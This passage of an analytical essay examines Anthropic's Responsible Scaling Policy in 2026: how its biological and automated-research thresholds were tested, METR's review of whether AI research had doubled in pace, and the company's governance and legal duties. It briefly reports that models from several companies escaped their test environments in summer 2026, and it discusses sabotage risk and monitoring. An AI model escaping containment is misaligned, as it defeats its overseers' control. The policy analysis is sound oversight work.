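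To get better evidence, Anthropic supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. Researchers who run such trials typically let some novices use an AI model, give others only ordinary resources such as the internet, and compare how many people in each group complete harmless tasks that need similar skills to dangerous ones. In its announcement, Anthropic does not describe the trial's design or give figures. It says only that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

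Trials like this can easily be inconclusive because few novices succeed at difficult laboratory work. Suppose that 11 of 100 people with a model finish the tasks, compared with 6 of 100 without one. The success rate is almost twice as high with the model, but a gap that large would arise by chance at least one time in five even if the model had no effect. To have a four in five chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the researchers would need about 480 people in each group, and a trial that large would probably take longer.

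A slow trial can show that the latest models are dangerous, but it can rarely show that they are safe. If a trial finds that last year's model helped novices a great deal, this year's model probably helps them at least as much. But a finding that last year's model made no difference is only weak evidence that this year's makes none.

Anthropic had wanted the threshold to make it adopt stronger safeguards and to help it persuade governments and competitors to act. Despite the ambiguity, it did adopt the safeguards, as a precaution. But its case to governments and competitors was weak. It had hoped to show them evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level, and it was itself unsure whether AI had.

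A newer threshold, for novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, may be even harder to test. Since a revision in May 2026, it depends on whether a well-resourced team with an AI model could develop and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic changed the wording to match the danger more closely, but it will again have to rely on substitute tests.

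### Redefining automated research

Anthropic worries about automated AI research because AI systems that improve their successors could make every other danger arrive sooner. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy split the threshold for this capability into two levels. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

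It soon became hard to judge whether a model had reached even the first level. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that safety would not depend on those assessments alone.

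Two weeks later, version 3.0 described the acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it meant the pace at which capabilities improve.

Version 3.4, in July, addressed another possibility, that AI might make progress much faster than it would otherwise be while the overall pace stays the same because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the two effects might keep cancelling out. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The company admitted in the changelog that the threshold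 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What doubling means

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, which it defines as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year.

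Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computation. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18 times.

If computation still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers would have to speed up by more than threefold, because they also need computation for their experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra of METR used a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. In that model, making algorithmic progress three times as fast takes 3² =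 9 times as much labour. Cotra guessed that the true figure was now about ten, since faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it shows how much the clarification in version 3.1 mattered. A 12-fold speedup would be far above a threshold of doubling researchers' productivity, whereas by Cotra's reasoning it is roughly what doubling progress would require.

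Anthropic compares the current pace with two baselines. One is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. The invented cases below give each pace in years of ordinary progress per year.

| Fastest earlier pace | Expected pace now without AI's help | Actual pace now | Has the pace doubled under the policy? |
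|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No, AI has only offset a slowdown |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No, progress would have sped up anyway |

Even in the first case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

### From August to November 2026

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the handling of automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, published that February, because the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence.

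Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report also covered Model 2, an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than any the company had released. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

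The private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

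METR published the calculation on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

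On the same day, METR published the results of a longer investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined internal data on Anthropic's models, computation and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

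| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or how to model task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fit the data about as well as the main one.

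Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, warned investors that the company might notice a significant acceleration only after the event. On 2 November the company added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

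A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of the company's research. But the policy's duties to delay apply to models that cross the threshold, and the company did not name one in the prospectus. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

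### The baseline and the cause

Whether progress has doubled in speed depends as much on the earlier pace as on the current one. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace was a quarter faster than the one METR measured, an acceleration of 1.9 times becomes 1.9 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.5 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got a lower figure of 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and suggested two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

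The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a related objection after METR's assessment, in a comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and stayed about the same after that. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same kind of training later.

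If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic may not have met the threshold. The policy requires a change that leads to further acceleration, and a single jump to a new steady pace would not. The jump may not even count as a doubling, because the policy refers to the fastest pace "we've observed" without significant help from AI, which could include OpenAI's pace after 2024.

METR judged that factors besides AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both findings support the view that Anthropic had met the threshold. But the 80 per cent figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

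### Late evidence and hidden evidence

Benchmark scores lag behind progress because researchers must do the work and train the model before anyone can test it. It then takes several models to show that the trend has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimated acceleration rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.9 times in six weeks as new data came in. One could still argue from the public models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace, but newer internal models made that argument much weaker.

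METR dates the faster trend from October 2025. If the pace has been double since then, Anthropic's models were about a year ahead of the old trend when the company announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement may not have been a year late, because AI seems to have become the main cause of the faster pace only later. But if a company waits for clear proof that the pace has doubled, much of the extra progress will already have happened.

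The words "or expect" in Anthropic's policy let the company act on a forecast, but outsiders have more trouble checking a forecast than a benchmark score. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also prevented METR from publishing some evidence, including the company's forecasts for future models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

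The best evidence that a company has found a way to speed up AI research may also show competitors how to do it. Readers can rely on METR's judgment, but METR thought they had to rely on it much more than would be ideal. METR also expects measurement to become more difficult. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

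### What the number achieved

Despite these problems, the factor of two gave Anthropic and its critics a definite threshold to argue about. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. If the policy had only required Anthropic to keep risk acceptable, METR might have endorsed the company's conclusion, and the public would have heard little about the pace of research. Because the policy set a number, METR could compare 1.97 with "less than a factor of 2" and explain why the comparison mattered. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, could use the published findings to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

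METR could calculate 1.97 only because Anthropic had let it read the private report. In its review of the February report, METR had also challenged a vaguer claim, that the risk was "very low", by showing that the evidence did not support it. Reviewers with good access can dispute general claims too, but a number makes the disagreement easier for everyone else to follow.

An exact line also encourages a company to report only which side of it a figure falls on. "Less than a factor of 2" describes 1.97 and 1.2 equally well. When estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter. If the company had been required to publish the central estimate and its range, readers would have learned more, and it would have been harder to take comfort from a figure just below the line.

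When the evidence is this uncertain, the outcome depends on how the policy treats doubt. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a doubtful case as a crossing. Now, Anthropic counts the threshold for automated research as met only if it determines that it is. Under the older rule, Anthropic would have had difficulty treating the threshold as uncrossed in August, when it said in a private report that an acceleration above a factor of two was plausible.

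Anthropic did eventually announce that it had met the threshold, which counts in its favour. But American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to tell investors. The announcement also had few consequences under its own policy, which no longer requires a halt at this threshold unless the company has certain evidence about its competitors. If the policy still required a pause at an acceleration of two, Anthropic would have been under the kind of pressure that Karnofsky described, with a much stronger reason to keep saying that 1.97 was below the threshold.

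## Whether general duties and procedures restrain a developer

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, its policy no longer contained a general promise to stop. The company still had to write reports, explain its decisions and sometimes let outsiders examine its reasoning. Duties like these may outlast thresholds and tests, but they are worth putting in a text that is hard to amend only if they sometimes change what a company does.

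### Who can change the policy

Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto.

The two people who propose changes to Anthropic's policy also apply it. Under version 3.4, they normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The officer also settles doubtful points of interpretation. The two must promptly share each decision with the board and the Trust, but usually only after they have made it. In an American state, the legislature, the governor and the courts would divide these jobs, and the voters would have to approve most amendments.

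### What Anthropic has made hard to change

The provisions that Anthropic has made hardest to change are in its corporate documents. Anthropic described them to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that two classes of Anthropic's stock have one share each. The Trust holds one of these shares and uses it to elect a majority of the board, a power with no expiry date. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders would keep this vote even if they gave away 98 per cent of their own stock. It lapses once the number of founders in the holding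 company has been below three for 90 days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give power to people who do not profit from the company's growth. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees are insulated from any financial interest in the company and can elect and remove directors. Trustees choose their own successors.

The LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the charter as it stood shortly before the share sale. Converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. The agreement governing the Trust was not public at the time, but loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the later filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust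 if the employees sided with them.

A vacancy can also weaken the Trust. The Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats, but in early October one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' directors included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties, so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others until the Trust filled the seat.

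None of the provisions that Lichtenberg and loops describe forbids Anthropic from training or releasing a model, however dangerous. The closest is a duty to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the Trust's directors a chance to object. Anthropic has therefore entrenched the rules on who decides but left the capability thresholds in a policy that the board can change at any meeting.

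This arrangement works well for new technology because directors can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the lawyers wrote the charter. But it restrains the company only if the directors want to restrain it and know enough to do so.

### What the procedures can force

Four procedures could give directors, or the public, a reason to object.

| Procedure | What it can force | What it leaves to Anthropic |
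|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | A published account of the risks, with reasons for going ahead | Whether the assessment is adequate and the risk worth taking |
| Compulsory outside review | Criticism by reviewers with no financial interest in the company | Whether a model is capable enough to require it, and whether to follow the advice |
| Review at the Trust's request | A review whenever the Trust wants one, by reviewers it has approved | What to do about the findings |
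| California's SB 53 | A published framework and a justification for each material change | The content of the framework and the quality of the justification |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to acknowledge when it believes a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It must report any safety goals it failed to meet and any notable departures from the safeguards it described last time. If it started using a risky model internally between reports, it must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable. These requirements make a bad decision harder to hide, but Anthropic can still admit that a risk is high and go ahead.

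Anthropic must send a report to outside reviewers only if it has concluded that a model covered by the report crosses the threshold for automated research, and if the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Trust can declare on its own that a report is too heavily redacted, but not that a model has crossed the threshold. The August 2026 report did not meet the first condition, although METR reviewed part of it anyway. The next report, due by February 2027, may be the first that Anthropic has to send to outside reviewers.

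Such reviewers would see almost everything, because Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They may publish their concerns about the report or the company's conduct, as long as they do not reveal confidential information. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days but does not have to wait for them before it acts.

The reports may also come too late. Suppose Anthropic starts using a model internally the day after a report's cutoff date. That report may appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that. Outside reviewers then need about another month, so they might publish their first assessment of the model about eight months after the company began using it. Anthropic must publish its own analysis within 30 days if it decides the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, but this again depends on the company's judgment.

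The Trust has been able to request a review since April 2026, and this power does not depend on any threshold. The power matters because few of the trustees are AI specialists. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees need outside experts to tell them whether a risk assessment is sound. But the review can be private, so the public may never learn what the experts told them.

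Trustees who receive a critical review can do more than publish it. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers of competitors' models, the Risk Report needs the Trust's approval, and the trustees can withhold it. They cannot veto a release in other cases, and they can never veto changes to the policy. But they can replace the directors they elected, and the new directors can refuse changes to the policy or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing directors is a drastic step for an ordinary disagreement about one model, but the threat of it may be enough, just as a legislature's power to impeach can influence a president who never faces a trial.

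### A legal duty to explain

SB 53 is the only one of the four procedures that Anthropic cannot abolish. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. It must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

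No official has to find the justification convincing. A developer could weaken its framework, release a model under the new version the same day and explain the change a month later. The maximum penalty is also small for a company that had just raised $81 billion. The more serious restraint is that a developer cannot lawfully depart from its published framework without first changing the text, and journalists, employees and legislators can see the change.

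Anthropic has limited even this effect by keeping two documents. Williams and Freund note that it has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. Anthropic says the Responsible Scaling Policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", but the compliance documents cover the definitions in laws such as SB 53. Anthropic may therefore be able to weaken a promise in the better-known policy without justifying the change under Californian law. The policy's own rule about publishing changes would still apply, but the board can amend that rule too.

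### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks to pretraining and the pause in general releases. He said the reason for the pause was that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. He also said the company had limited its own use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

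No written rule seems to have required the delay to pretraining. The policy's duties to delay apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or strong evidence that they all have strong safeguards. Amodei described the leading American companies as close together, which makes the first condition unlikely, and he did not claim that the second was met. He called the company's actions voluntary and unilateral. The policy says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this does not require it to pause.

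The pause in releases comes closer to following a written provision. Anthropic has committed to keeping its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as the first generation, and it expects to be able to argue strongly that its models do not make such attacks much more likely. Amodei said that more capable models needed better classifiers, but he did not claim that the existing ones had become worse. Anthropic could therefore probably have released the models without breaking the commitment, though it might not have met the expectation. If the weak classifiers were the ones against hacking, neither the commitment nor the expectation applies, because the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

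Anthropic also went beyond its written commitments by limiting internal use. Those commitments require it to analyse and report the risks of such models, but not to restrict the models.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay shows how hard it is to predict how a company will use broad discretion. In this case Anthropic was more cautious than expected, but investors and competitors had no more warning than they would have had of a decision to speed up.

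Anthropic also decides when to end the delay. Amodei said the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January, but he did not publish a standard for "enough". Commenters on StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell a real delay from a natural gap between training runs, when the company might use its computers for later stages of training. One replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Embedded evaluators might also be able to check, since METR and others now have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees.

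The six-week delay may have little effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. But the six weeks could still be useful for Amodei's stated aim, which was to gain time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

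It is unclear whether the procedures contributed to these decisions. Amodei announced the decisions within weeks of METR's findings on the pace of Anthropic's research, which fits the idea that outside scrutiny led to more caution. But he did not cite those findings as a reason, and Anthropic was also under political pressure after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI. Investors did not object, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have helped.

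### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei hopes a federal law will eventually require all developers to take steps like these. He proposes five principles, three of which are mainly procedures.

| Principle | Type | Threshold or number it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use | Procedure | A definition of a new frontier model |
| Testing by government agencies or licensed bodies | Procedure | The same definition |
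| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Procedure | A definition of a frontier company |
| A speed limit on AI that improves its successors | Rule with an adjustable number | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Rule or general duty, depending on the version | Capability thresholds, or a cap on computing power for research |

Even the procedures need a threshold to set whom they cover, and a poor one can leave out the models that matter most, as California's compute threshold has done. But an error in that threshold only makes the wrong companies write reports or admit evaluators, whereas an error in the last two could stop a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue.

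The speed limit would require a developer to wait before using a "significantly" more capable model to improve future ones. The 60-day period is easy to measure, and an agency could lengthen it without new legislation. Deciding which models are "significantly" more capable is harder. Suppose the law required a wait for any model at least 10 per cent better than the last one. A company that improved its models by 3 per cent at a time would never have to wait, although after ten steps its model would be about 34 per cent better (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

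Lifland's group supports the idea and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. However, the group generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if companies could avoid the wait by taking small steps.

For the fifth principle, Amodei considered two methods. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and use of models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making AI safer, while Lifland prefers the first. Computing power is measurable, but the second method requires officials to judge both how dangerous a model is and how good its safeguards are.

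Amodei would give such decisions to a government body that follows a well-defined administrative process, so that officials do not decide arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies. Both therefore accept that for now a law would have to entrench a decision-maker more firmly than a standard of safety. Anthropic's charter does much the same, but under such a law the company would not choose the decision-maker.

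### Whether procedures become paperwork

Procedures can become a substitute for safety when staff learn to produce documents that satisfy reviewers and managers treat a completed checklist as proof that a model is safe. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company has followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good, so a company could pass it every year while taking increasing risks.

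Williams and Freund similarly object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so in most cases it is "grading its own homework". They also think that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause, and so would do less to make governments act. Procedures also did not prevent the incidents of summer 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of their test environments. The companies' frameworks were mainly about larger catastrophes, but the incidents still give some reason to doubt that careful paperwork leads to careful engineering.

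Defenders of procedures can reply that a requirement to write down reasons creates evidence even if the company would rather it did not, such as the private Risk Report that METR used. Williams and Freund, despite their criticism, think no other frontier developer explains in such a structured way why it goes ahead with its models, including those it uses only internally. This is largely why they came to view the revised policy more favourably.

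Procedures also enable several groups to object, though each has limits. Anthropic's employees can learn of a problem early but have no vote on releases. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Outside reviewers can publish criticism, but it may appear months after the decision. The trustees can replace most of the board but depend on others for technical advice. The procedures work best when these groups help one another, such as when an employee's complaint leads the Trust to order a review.

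Embedded evaluators could make this more likely because they see evidence while the company is still deciding. In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and they were at work by the end of November. They are currently there with the company's permission. If a law required developers to admit them, as he proposes, a company could not send them away after an unwelcome finding.

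Liability offers some protection against empty compliance. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that obeying an AI safety law should not shield a company from being sued if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer that had completed every report would then still have to convince a court that it had acted reasonably. But a court would normally decide this only after the harm had occurred.

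Williams and Freund suggest a procedure that would apply earlier, requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. This would place little burden on Anthropic, and it would put the decision before directors whom the Trust can remove. But it would also require a capability threshold, and if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached it, they could still keep the release decision from the board.
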